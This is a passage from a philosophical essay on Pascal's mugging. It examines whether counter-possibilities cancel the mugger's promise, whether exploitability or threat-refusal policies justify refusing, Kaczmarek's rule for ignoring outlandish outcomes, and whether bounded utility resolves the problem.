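Other assumptions do favour caution. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead of 2, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10^−12 about 370-fold and then refuse the hundredfold return. A known tendency to overestimate would justify a further cut. Arnauld's general conclusion therefore still holds despite the arithmetic mistake. Allowing for error changes how large a promise has to be, but some promise is still large enough.

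## Do opposite possibilities cancel the promise?

The mugger counts only one way for Pascal to gain a vast reward, which is to pay and have the mugger keep his word. But some other being, a counter-mugger, might give 10^18 happy days to each person who refuses to hand over their wallet. If Pascal thinks the two stories equally likely, he has the same chance of the reward whether or not he pays, so he may as well keep his 10 livres.

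Let *p* be his credence that paying will bring *N* days, and *q* his credence that refusing will bring the same *N* days. Paying is better only when

(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *c*,

where *c* is the price. A chance that paying brings *N* days of misery has the same effect as a chance that refusing brings *N* days of bliss, so *q* can cover that as well.

The idea comes from the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. Later critics imagined gods who dislike gamblers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions Michael Martin's "perverse master" (1983), who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. It adds that the rival reward could also come from a machine that gave out infinite pleasure. Yudkowsky's original post has a "Professor God" who lets only atheists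 into heaven.

Rival gods who offer infinite prizes tie in expected value even if one is far less likely than another, but with finite prizes the probabilities matter. If Pascal thinks the counter-mugger is a tenth as likely as the mugger, the counter-mugger cancels only a tenth of the promise. In Bostrom's example, paying would still bring Pascal an expected 90 utils more than refusing, before subtracting the 1 util he gives up.

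### The stranger in the alley

Hiller and Hasan develop the counter-mugger into a full reply. In their story, the mugger's boss and her colleagues are closing in and Pascal is reaching for his wallet when a stranger asks how anyone knows that these people are all on the same side. If Pascal declines the 1,000 quadrillion days and the mugger walks off dejected, one of the colleagues might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal replies that he thought they were reluctant to give anything possible a probability of zero.

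The stranger then asks the mugger for a probability distribution over all the other offers Pascal might get if he declines. The mugger objects, much as Pascal did earlier, that there are too many to think of and that the question is unfair. The stranger asks whether those offers are any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, and the mugger can only reply that he is there in person and has given his word.

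Hiller and Hasan argue that the trick works by making one remote possibility salient, meaning that Pascal has taken it into account in his decision, whether individually or as one of a long series covered by a formula. Refusing also has equally remote possible outcomes, but Pascal leaves them out because nobody has mentioned them.

Pascal suggests that the two sides match because all stories that overturn the laws of nature have roughly the same minimal probability. The mugger rightly objects that some of these stories combine others, so they must be less likely than the stories they combine. The stranger instead claims that the unlikely outcomes of one choice pair off with unlikely outcomes of the other that have the same probability and value. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, or in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it. As far as anyone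 can tell, the two outcomes are equally likely, so Pascal can ignore both.

Under the resulting rule, you may set aside a newly noticed possibility if the other side of the choice has a matching one that you had also overlooked. To set aside a series of possibilities, you need a second series that matches the first one to one.

### Why this differs from ignoring small probabilities

Hiller and Hasan think it irrational to treat a probability as zero just because it is small. Their Pascal gives driving as an example. The greenhouse gases from one trip have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better. Nothing fully offsets the difference, so it counts against frivolous drives, however small it is.

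The mugger replies that Pascal might reasonably fear being knocked out and robbed. But the blow could land ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these possibilities is perhaps less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. If Pascal may ignore the promise, the mugger asks, why not ignore each of the blows, and so all of them? The stranger answers that moving away makes every one of these blows less likely and makes no matching set of blows more likely, so Pascal steps back.

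The fair lottery with 10^16 tickets and a prize of 10^18 happy days also has no obvious counterpart. Pascal doesn't get an equal chance of the prize by keeping his money, so on this view he should still buy a ticket. Hiller and Hasan are less sure about the St. Petersburg game. Their Pascal says that fifty heads in a row would make him suspect he was crazy or living in a faulty simulation, and he wonders whether he might then be just as likely to get the reward however the coins fell. The chance of fifty heads is about 10^−15, so the suspicion is reasonable. But the prize cancels out only if the casino is no more likely to award it after fifty heads than after an immediate tail, which is a much stronger claim.

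Pairing also becomes unreliable when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose infinitely many remote outcomes of paying each contribute 2 utils, and so do infinitely many outcomes of refusing. If we pair the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, nothing is left over. But if we pair the second outcome of paying with the first of refusing, the third with the second and so on, every outcome of refusing still has a partner, and the first outcome of paying is left over, worth twice the wallet. Anyone using the rule needs a reason to prefer one pairing to the other.

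### How exact does the match have to be?

When the mugger hears about the flying wallet, he jokes that his business has been slow, so Pascal probably has the bigger sink. The wallet is slightly more likely to land in a bigger sink, and that small difference in probability matters far more when the outcome is 10^18 happy days than when it is a wet wallet.

In Bostrom's offer *p* is 10^−16, *N* is 10^18 and the wallet is worth 1 util. For the difference to be worth less than the wallet, *q* can't fall short of *p* by more than 10^−18, which is 1% of *p*. The tolerance shrinks as the promise grows:

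| Days promised | Expected value of the promise at *p* = 10^−16 | Largest shortfall in *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 utils | 1% |
| 10^20 | 10,000 utils | 0.01% |
| 10^30 | 10^14 utils | one part in 10^14 |
| a googolplex | 10^(10^100 − 16) utils | one part in 10^(10^100 − 16) |

For a googolplex of days, the two credences have to agree to about a googol decimal places.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that, if you pay, the mugger is just as likely to kill 3^^^3 people as to save them. He replies that the two possibilities won't balance exactly unless some mathematical rule requires it. Even if their priors did balance, the mugger said he would save the people, and that promise is surely not exactly as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. In Pascal's case, a 2% difference is enough to justify paying. If muggers who reward payers and muggers who reward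 refusers were equally likely beforehand, and the first kind is 2% more likely to say what this mugger said, then paying is worth 1.96 utils more than refusing, for a price of 1.

Commenters on the 2007 post had already argued about whether opposite possibilities cancel. One said that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause enormous suffering in the world outside our simulation but could just as easily save lives, so it was nothing to worry about. Another agreed about the typing but thought the mugger's threat was different because it was slight evidence. A third doubted that even the typing's possible harms and benefits cancel, since they belong to different hypotheses and nothing guarantees that the computed priors of those hypotheses will be equal.

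On a complexity prior, a difference of one bit between the two stories already exceeds Pascal's 1% tolerance. But which story needs the extra bit may depend on the choice of universal machine. Two people with equally reasonable complexity priors could then disagree about whether typing ten letters saved many people or killed them. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to act on the imbalance, but it doesn't remove the imbalance.

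Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, has a descendant of Pascal face the same difficulty when choosing where to buy groceries. A mugger warns him that the road to one shop passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. Pascal responds with a story in that shop's favour. Its branding is a soothing blue and its rival's is a fierce orange, so his custom might help the blue shop survive and keep some future leader calm. He admits that the risks may not be exactly equal but proposes to treat them as if they were, since nobody could work out the difference. The mugger answers that having a story for each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference matters. With the ten quadrillion future lives that he and Pascal have agreed on, a difference of 10^−16 in the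 chance of extinction is worth one life. Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of these risks are equal, but they concede that their argument works only in those cases.

### Does ignorance make the two sides equal?

The stranger's own defence is that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set than from the other. This appeals to indifference, the principle that you should give equal credence to alternatives when nothing you know favours either.

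The principle is better than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Suppose someone shows you a bent coin and you don't know which way it is bent. You can be certain that it isn't fair and still give heads a credence of exactly one half, because every bias towards heads is as likely as the same bias towards tails. So your credences can balance exactly without any coincidence in the world. The same is true of typing QWERTYUIOP, if you know nothing that bears on whether it would help or harm.

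But a little evidence can upset this balance. If you start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, one toss that lands heads raises your credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. The mugger has told Pascal which choice he will reward, so Pascal can treat the opposite possibilities as equally likely only if the mugger's statement is no evidence at all.

### Can the mugger's word count for nothing?

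A commenter on the original post said the mugger's promise counts for something, for the natural reason that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objected that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If that is true, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has already told an outrageous lie to get money.

The earlier argument that his request makes his powers less likely doesn't settle this. That argument is about whether he is a powerful being or a fraud, but the balance depends on which of two powerful beings is more likely. One rewards people who pay, and the other claims to but secretly rewards people who refuse. Neither has more use for a wallet than the other, so the request lowers *p* and *q* together.

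Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and each would tell the truth about its intentions with probability *t*. After Pascal hears the offer, the ratio of *p* to *q* is *t*/(1 − *t*). To refuse an offer of 10^18 days, he has to put *t* at no more than about 50.25%, and for 10^20 days the limit falls to about 50.0025%.

Complete ignorance about such beings might justify exactly 50%. But suppose Pascal allows a 1% chance that they resemble humans who keep their promises 80% of the time, and gives them a 50% chance of honesty otherwise. Then *t* is 50.3%, and paying is worth about 1.2 utils more than refusing, for a price of 1. A very slight suspicion that Operators of the Seventh Dimension are a little like us is enough to cost him his wallet. (If he suspected instead that they usually lie, he would have an equally extravagant reason to refuse.)

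Hiller and Hasan can reply that Pascal might receive his bliss from someone other than the mugger. Their Pascal ends up saying that it seems just as likely to arrive whether or not he hands over the wallet. But a chance of bliss that doesn't depend on his choice doesn't affect the comparison between paying and refusing. Suppose he has a 10^−10 chance of unexplained bliss in any case, a million times his credence in the mugger. His total chance is 10^−10 + 10^−16 if he pays and 10^−10 if he refuses, and the difference is still worth 100 utils. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about the many-gods objection. If choosing 1 in a game wins you a lottery ticket and choosing 0 doesn't, the number of tickets people win at other tables is irrelevant.

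Silent beings who reward only those who refuse would change the calculation. If the mugger's request lowers *p* to 10^−19 while the chance of these silent counter-muggers remains 10^−16, refusing is worth about 100 utils more than paying. Pascal keeps his wallet, but his decision still depends on a remote chance of a vast reward. He should even accept a beating that takes away 50 happy days rather than hand over his wallet. Silent beings who reward only those who pay are just as easy to imagine, and if Pascal counts them too, the two groups cancel out. That leaves the mugger's own probability of 10^−19, which he can offset by promising more.

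### What if the credences are only ranges?

Perhaps nobody has credences precise enough for a 1% difference to be meaningful. Hiller and Hasan's mugger lets Pascal give a range, and he answers with one from just above zero to one in 10 quadrillion. Suppose his ranges for *p* and *q* both run from 10^−17 to 10^−15. For a promise of 10^18 days, the net gain from paying is then anywhere between −991 and +989 utils, so his credences don't determine which choice is better.

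He then needs a further rule to determine what he should do. A permissive rule lets him choose any option that is best on at least one pair of credences in his ranges. He may keep his wallet, but handing it over would be equally rational, and most people who object to the mugging think paying is a mistake. The rule also leaves too many ordinary choices undecided. If opening an umbrella might have vast effects in either direction, the range of expected values for that act also includes large gains and large losses, so the benefit of staying dry isn't enough to determine whether he should open it.

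A cautious rule compares the worst cases. At the bottom of the ranges, paying is worth 10 − 1 = 9 utils and refusing is worth 10, so Pascal refuses. But if the mugger's word raises the bottom of the range for *p* by a fifth, to 1.2 × 10^−17, paying is worth at least 11 utils, and Pascal pays. He refuses only if the lower limit for *p* is no more than 10% above the other range's lower limit when the promise is 10^18 days, or 0.1% above it when the promise is 10^20. Vague credences allow a larger discrepancy than precise ones, but the mugger can still overcome it by promising more days.

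### When evidence tips the balance

If Pascal learns something that favours one side, Hiller and Hasan's rule no longer lets him set the promise aside. The stranger concedes that perhaps Pascal should take the offer if the two sides are not equivalent. This responsiveness to evidence is an advantage over a leverage penalty so severe that even evidence like a hole in the sky can't overcome it.

A little evidence is enough to upset the balance between opposite possibilities. Suppose the mugger has borrowed small sums from Pascal three times and repaid them as promised. If Pascal began with no idea how honest the man was, treating him like the bent coin, three kept promises raise the chance that he will keep the next one to 4/5. Pascal's credence that paying will bring the 10^18 days might still be only 10^−16, since repaying small loans doesn't require magical powers. But *q* is now a quarter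 of *p*, and paying is worth 75 utils more than refusing. Few people would hand over a wallet for a promise of quadrillions of years of bliss because the mugger had repaid three loans, so a balance between opposite possibilities can't be their main reason for refusing.

Evidence of the mugger's power, by contrast, can increase the advantage of paying even if it gives no indication of *which* choice the mugger will reward. Suppose the sky opens, and Pascal's credence that the mugger can and will reward one choice or the other rises to one in 1,000. If Pascal still puts the chance of honesty at 50.3%, the gap between *p* and *q* is now 6 × 10^−6, and the advantage of paying has grown from about 1.2 utils to 6 trillion. To treat the two sides as balanced, he would have to be far surer than before that such beings lie exactly as often as they tell the truth.

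### Reversing the argument

People who can't calculate *p* and *q* can use an informal reversal test based on the counter-mugger. They take the reasoning that recommends an act because of some remote possibility, replace the act with its opposite, and ask whether what they know supports the new version equally well. If it does, they ignore the possibility and decide on ordinary grounds. Diderot's remark about the imam is such a reversal. The test also lets them ignore QWERTYUIOP and the possibility that the next person they meet might be silently offering them bliss for their wallet, since that person might as easily be offering it for keeping the wallet.

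The test fails when people accept any opposite story, however weak. A seat belt could trap a driver in a burning car, but belts save far more people than they trap. Someone who ignored that difference would drive without a belt, and could excuse every frivolous trip because the emissions might somehow do good. The test gives a reason to ignore a risk only when the two stories are about equally likely, and crash statistics or climate science can show that they aren't.

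The test can also fail to dismiss a proposal that deserves dismissal. Suppose the opposite possibility is that the mugger rewards people for refusing. This has at least slightly less support than his offer, because he said the opposite. Most people would treat the two probabilities as close enough to equal and walk away. That is a sensible habit, but it rounds a small difference down to zero, which expected utility theory does not allow when that difference, multiplied by the promised payoff, is worth more than the wallet. A mugger who knows the test can also prepare for it by repaying a few small loans first.

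## Is being exploitable a reason to refuse?

Many people refuse the mugger because they don't want to be easy to exploit. Yudkowsky wondered in his first post whether his own reluctance was an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls the deal a money pump or a Dutch book (a set of bets that together guarantee a loss), and objects that the mugger can repeat it until his victim is broke. The mugger could also ask for something other than money, such as spreading a new cult, spending a lifetime searching the Bible for messages from God, or helping to bomb some buildings.

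Calling the payer exploitable conflates three complaints: that his preferences are incoherent, that he is almost certain to end up poorer, and that more muggers will come once they hear he pays.

### Is paying incoherent?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves him worse off for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. He ends up with A again and less money, even though he knew in advance which trades were coming. Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that Pascal should pay.

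According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, a Dutch-book argument has to show that someone will act to his guaranteed disadvantage, and that a bookie who knows no more than he does can exploit him. Pascal's deal meets neither condition. Pascal thinks he has a 10^−16 chance of gaining 10^18 happy days, so given his beliefs, the loss isn't guaranteed. The mugger also knows whether he has magical powers, and Pascal doesn't. A dealer who knows that a painting is a fake can cheat a coherent buyer in the same way.

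Repeating the deal doesn't turn it into a money pump. If the mugger came back on 1,000 nights and Pascal found him equally credible each time, Pascal would give up 1,000 happy days for promises he values at 100,000. The LessWrong post *Money pumping* proves that someone whose preferences satisfy the other standard axioms is immune to what it calls weak money pumps if and only if those preferences also satisfy independence. Independence roughly means that the person can judge each lottery in isolation. Maximizing expected utility satisfies all these axioms as long as the expected utilities are finite.

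Pascal can be exploited when expected utilities are infinite. Suppose he has a free ticket for a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are days of happiness, and he wins 64 days. A new ticket has infinite expected value, so he will give up the 64 days and one more day to get it. He would do the same whatever he had won, so he can be certain before the first toss that he will end up with a ticket just like his first one and one less day of happiness. This is a good argument against letting expected utilities become infinite, but the mugger's offer is worth only 100 utils, and accepting it doesn't involve any such trade.

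### Does it matter that he will almost certainly lose?

One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if each $10 payment has a one in a quadrillion chance of success, someone who owned all the money in the world would have a 94% chance of running out before any payment succeeded. Pascal's odds are ten times worse, so if he paid a mugger every second, it would take about 317 million years for the expected number of successes to reach one.

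People often defend expected value with the law of large numbers, which says that the average result approaches the expected value over enough independent trials. Pascal will never have enough trials. Another commenter pointed out that even an infinite number might not be enough, because most of the doubt is about whether the mugger's magic exists at all, and if it doesn't, Pascal gets nothing for any of his payments.

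That weakens one argument for maximizing expected value, but it doesn't show that taking a long shot is a mistake. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children. If you give her the loose change you are carrying, she will hand the medicine over, but only if snow is falling on Los Angeles at daybreak a week later. You will almost certainly lose your change, yet Kaczmarek thinks any minimally considerate person would accept. Anyone who agrees needs an objection to the mugger's offer other than that it is a long shot.

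Running out of money does matter in one respect, because someone who gives everything to frauds can't pay an honest mugger who turns up later. Under expected utility theory, Pascal should therefore save his money for whichever mugger offers the best combination of credibility and reward, so he would be more selective but still pay.

### What if paying attracts more muggers?

The remaining complaint is about reputation. One commenter warned that if you give one mugger ten dollars, anyone in the world can take ten dollars from you as often as they like. Another, replying to Yudkowsky, feared that "once word gets around, the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes."

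A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose Pascal has a 10^−16 chance of ever meeting an Operator who will keep a promise of *N* days, and his reputation doesn't affect that chance. Frauds make the same offer, and he meets *F* of them if people know that he pays. Each wallet costs him 1 util. A policy of paying everyone is then worth about

10^−16 × *N* − *F*,

while a policy of paying nobody is worth 0. He can't lose more than he has, which at most is a whole life of about 25,000 happy days.

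| Days promised | Value of paying if he loses 1 wallet | If he loses 1,000 wallets | If he loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 99 utils | −900 utils | −24,900 utils |
| 10^20 | 9,999 utils | 9,000 utils | −15,000 utils |
| 10^22 | 999,999 utils | 999,000 utils | 975,000 utils |

A thousand fraudsters are enough to make Bostrom's offer a bad one. But they can take only so much from Pascal and can promise him any number of days, so he should pay when promised more than 2.5 × 10^20 days, even if it ruins him.

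Pascal doesn't need a policy of refusal to avoid losing money when muggers offer 10^18 days. If he expects a thousand frauds, his credence in each mugger falls to about 10^−19, which makes the offer worth a tenth of a util, so he refuses when he hears it. If he finds the later muggers as credible as the first, each one brings him a deal with a surplus of 99 utils, so his reputation benefits him. A policy of refusal saves him money only if he expects to misjudge muggers when he meets them, as Russell's Pascal does.

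A policy of refusing can therefore do better than paying, however large the promise, only if the policy changes the probability of the vast outcome itself, which it might do when the mugger makes a threat.

### Why refusing can work against threats

Yudkowsky's mugger wants five dollars, and killing 3^^^^3 people won't get him the money. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) observes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is irrational or harms the threatener. *Credible commitments*, a text on strategic threats and promises, explains that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise burdens him when it succeeds. Threatening someone who never gives in therefore brings the threatener only a burden. If everyone knows that the target always refuses, nobody has a reason to threaten him, and the 3^^^^3 people may be safer.

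The reputation has to be public. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential victim could announce that she will never give in. Giving in would then damage her credibility, which makes the announcement more believable. It cites the public policy of the United States as an example. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that rewrites its own goals, in a way potential blackmailers can verify, so that giving in to blackmail is enormously bad for it. They argue that an AI should make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old goals. Likewise, the target's policy must reduce the expected number of deaths, judged by what he values now.

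Suppose there are two kinds of Matrix Lord. Extortionists threaten only people who are known to pay, and zealots threaten everybody. Both kill their hostages if the target refuses, and 1% of the time they kill them even if he pays. A target who always pays faces a 1% chance of the killings from either kind, while one who always refuses is safe from extortionists but certain to see the hostages killed if the Lord is a zealot. The five dollars are too small to matter, so refusing is better if fewer than 1% of Lords are zealots, and paying is better if more are. Neither the number of hostages nor the credence that Matrix Lords exist affects which policy is better.

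Reputation matters more here than it did with the offer. If an extortionist comes back ten times because the target keeps paying, each visit carries another 1% risk, and refusing is better as long as zealots make up less than about 9% of Lords. But if Lords always kept their word once paid, any chance of a zealot would favour paying. A Lord who intends to kill the hostages whatever the target does adds the same risk to both policies, so he doesn't affect which is better.

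It is hard to be confident that zealots are rare. Missing out on five dollars seems unlikely to deter someone who can simulate 3^^^^3 people. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably to carry it out, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational or actually being so. A Matrix Lord who threatens 3^^^^3 people over five dollars already appears irrational. A policy of refusal is most likely to deter ordinary frauds, who couldn't have carried out the threat anyway, so deterring them saves the target money but no lives.

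### Why it doesn't work against the offer

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. It says this solves Yudkowsky's version but not Bostrom's, because the offer Bostrom's mugger makes would benefit both sides if it were honest. An honest Operator who hears that Pascal never pays will offer the happy days to someone else, so the policy makes the promised reward less likely as well as the threatened harm.

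Pascal might describe the offer as a threat to withhold 10^18 happy days. Whether that is fair depends on what the mugger would do by default. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* tentatively defines a person's default as the option in which they spend fewer resources merely as a means to something else. By that standard, the mugger's default is not to use his magic, so Pascal has received an offer rather than a threat.

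Refusing cannot deter a threat that someone has already made. An updateless target, like the one in Mennen's example, keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand. He may refuse even a threat that he believes, because people with a policy of refusing receive fewer threats. But the best policy depends on the proportion of zealots, including any Lord who has committed himself to threatening everyone regardless of their policies. Choosing a policy in advance also does not help Pascal with the offer, because with the same credence he would have planned to accept it.

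### Wilkinson's suggestion

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that accepting fanaticism is more plausible than accepting the consequences of rejecting it. In an online discussion of the paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, Wilkinson said he would accept a moral version of Pascal's Wager, in which the stakes go beyond one's own welfare, but thought that the mugging was probably avoidable. The mugging requires another agent who acts strategically, and he suggested that someone could maximize expected value and still escape if their decision rule took fuller account of strategic interaction. He called this speculation and had no concrete proposal. He also conceded that he gives moral muggings some positive probability, so he would face such cases "if anyone really wanted to exploit me".

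The suggestion is more promising for threats than for offers, because a reputation for refusing makes the vast bad outcome less likely only in the case of threats. It would also leave many similar decisions unchanged. In Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of allowing vast numbers of blissful lives in the distant future. Nobody is trying to exploit you, and by Wilkinson's reasoning the research is better, however small its chance of success, if enough lives are at stake.

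### Are fanatics easier to cheat?

Kaczmarek thinks fanatics can take the warlord's gamble without becoming easy victims for muggers. He compares it with an offer from a shifty man who wants your pocket change in return for a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would play the warlord's game and back away from the man. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our understanding of how the world works, whereas we would have to abandon that understanding if the spell worked.

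Kaczmarek first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their model of the world. This goes wrong when they are unsure which model is right. Suppose you think string theory and its rival, loop quantum gravity, are equally likely to be true. Switching on a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is. Kaczmarek gives the disaster a distance of 1 from reality on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity, for an average of 50.5. That already seems fairly outlandish, but ignoring the danger would clearly be wrong. He also constructs a case with three possible events. Two have 49% support each but average distances of about 102, while the third has 2% support and an average distance of about 98. With a cut-off of 100, you could ignore the two likely events and plan as if the unlikely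 one were certain.

His final rule therefore takes probability into account. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that together receive a tiny share of your credence. You may ignore outlandish outcomes, so Pascal may treat the offer as a certain loss of his wallet, however many days the mugger promises. The snow still counts, because it is consistent with models you find credible.

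Kaczmarek notices that because the rule permits people to refuse the mugger but doesn't require it, it also awkwardly permits them to choose the worse of two bets. If two outlandish bets are equally unlikely and one has twice the reward of the other, they may ignore the larger reward while counting the smaller one. A rule that forbade all outlandish bets would avoid this, but Kaczmarek is reluctant to call it irrational to take a chance on magic.

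He claims that under the rule a mugger can no longer win just by raising the promise, because our understanding of the world sets a strict upper limit on what any one person can do. A promise above that limit has to involve something fantastic. If he is right, his fanatic never has to act on such a promise, and in practice behaves much like someone with bounded utility. He doesn't claim that the rule stops all cheating, since the warlord could still be lying and could dump the medicine in the sea whatever the weather.

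But the limit may be very high. Balfour's mugger told a story that involved only a diplomat, a treaty and ten quadrillion future lives, none of which contradicts our understanding of physics. Under Kaczmarek's rule, a fanatic still may not ignore that story, even though a stranger could invent many others like it.

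## Would a limit on value solve the problem?

Kaczmarek relies on a limit to what one person can bring about. Pascal could instead give up his unbounded utility function and put a limit of *B* utils on how much any outcome is worth to him. A simple function of this kind is

*U(x)* = *B*(1 − e^(−*x*/*B*)),

where *x* is the number of happy days and e is about 2.718. If *B* is one million, 1,000 days are worth 999.5 utils, so over a short period Pascal values each day almost as much as the last. A million days are worth about 632,000 utils and five million are worth about 993,000. No number of days is worth a million.

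### How low must the limit be?

If Pascal's credence in the promise is *p*, the offer is worth *p* × *U(x)*, which is always less than *p* × *B*. He can refuse every promise, however large, if *p* × *B* is no more than the wallet's value. The wallet is worth 1 util and his credence is 10^−16, so *B* must be at most 10^16 for him to refuse them all.

| Limit *B* | Value of the promised 10^18 days | Most that any promise could be worth |
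|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−10 utils | 10^−10 utils |
| 10^16 | just under 1 util | 1 util |
| 10^17 | 10 utils | 10 utils |
| 10^18 | 63 utils | 100 utils |
| 10^20 | 99.5 utils | 10,000 utils |

Pascal still pays if the limit is 10^18, so the limit has to be low as well as finite. Kosonen likewise notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that people with bounded utility will pay the mugger if the bound is high enough.

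A low limit has some advantages. Pascal no longer needs his credence to shrink as the promise grows, and he can refuse even when he knows the odds. With *B* at a million, he would decline a ticket in the fair lottery for happy days, which he would still buy if his only reason for refusing the mugger were doubt about the mugger's honesty. He also remains open to evidence. If the sky opened and his credence rose to one in 1,000, the offer would be worth almost 1,000 utils, and he would hand over the wallet.

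The mugger can still get something from Pascal by asking for less. At the original credence, Pascal would pay up to 10^−10 utils, or a ten-billionth of his wallet, which seems harmless.

### Arguments from infinite gambles

Bounded utility avoids the divergent sums in de Blanc's theorem and gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the prize starts at 2 and doubles with each further toss. If the prizes are happy days and the bound *B* is a million, a ticket is worth about 20 utils.

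Hájek and Jackson say unbounded utility is consistent with the standard axioms, whereas Kosonen holds that those axioms require a bound. The disagreement seems to be about which gambles the axioms cover. If they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, utility can be unbounded. If they also cover the St. Petersburg game, unbounded utility violates continuity just as infinite utility does, because any chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility. Restricting the theory to finite gambles would not help someone with a complexity prior, because every action available to them is a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

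The philosopher Vann McGee found a way to exploit a person with unbounded utility using bets that each have a finite expected value. Alice Blair's recent defence of bounded utility, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, relies partly on his proof. The bets depend on a coin that is tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 loses 1 util if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 3 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 2 loses 4 on toss 2 and wins 9 on toss 3. Bet 3 loses 10 on toss 3 and wins 21 on toss 4. In the later bets too, each loss is 1 util larger than the previous bet's win, and each win is 1 util more than double the loss. The expected values are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so every bet is worth taking. But someone who takes them all always ends up 1 util poorer. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for instance, they win 9 from bet 2 and lose 10 on bet 3. The stakes more than double each time, so nobody could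 offer the whole series to a person with bounded utility.

Blair admits that nobody has time for infinitely many bets. McGee's answer was that it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. A commenter on Blair's post compared the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which comes to plus infinity or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped. This shows that some sums have no value, not that there is a largest whole number. That is a fair reply to the mathematics, but it is less helpful to someone deciding which bets to accept, who needs a reason to stop even though the next bet always looks good.

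### Would you stake a long and happy life?

The economist Robert Aumann gave a simpler reason for a bound in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977). Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some prize is so good that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing means something as bad as immediate death. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

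The argument is persuasive, but it requires a much lower limit than refusing the mugger does. Suppose Pascal has 25,000 happy days ahead of him. If his limit is 10^16 utils, he refuses Bostrom's mugger, but he would still trade his whole future for slightly more than a one in 400 billion chance of the best possible outcome. If his limit is a million utils, he would need a chance of about 2.5%. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out more generally that theories that rule out the most extreme long shots still tend to recommend some counterintuitive ones.

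Lehmann thinks the argument fails against *infinite* utilities. If a long and happy life already has infinite utility, and nothing is better, no prize would be worth risking it for. But then a patient with a few weeks to live should give them up for any chance of such a life, including a 10^−16 chance of surviving an operation that will otherwise kill him at once. Lehmann denies that this preference is irrational. I find it hard to see why anyone troubled by Pascal's mugger would be happy with it.

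### Mennen's case against linear value

Mennen thinks people fall for the mugging because they assume that value is linear in lives, so that *n* copies of an inhabited planet are worth *n* times as much as one, whatever else exists. He asks them to choose between two futures. In the first, humanity is certain to grow into a civilization of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct now. If value is linear, the second is ten times better, since a tenth of 10^102 is 10^101. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the first. The probabilities are ordinary, so people's trouble estimating tiny chances can't explain this choice.

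A commenter objected that people may assign an extra penalty to a future with nobody in it. Mennen replied that larger populations in both futures would outweigh any fixed penalty.

The example supports diminishing value, but it doesn't show that value has a limit. Someone who valued a population by the cube root of its size would also choose the first future, and cube roots grow without limit. Bostrom's mugger could persuade that person by promising more than 10^48 days. If value grew only with the natural logarithm of the number of days, he would have to promise about 10^(4.3 × 10^15) days, which is still far less than a googolplex.

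Mennen has a more direct argument for a limit. Unbounded utility means that, for any sacrifice and any probability, some outcome is good enough to justify making that sacrifice for that chance. He concludes that anyone who would refuse the mugger no matter the stakes already has bounded utility, whatever they say about their values. This follows only if they maximize expected utility and their credence doesn't fall as the promise rises. The fair lottery meets the second condition. But people who refuse the ticket no matter the stakes may be following a different rule for risky choices, so their refusal doesn't prove that their values have a limit.

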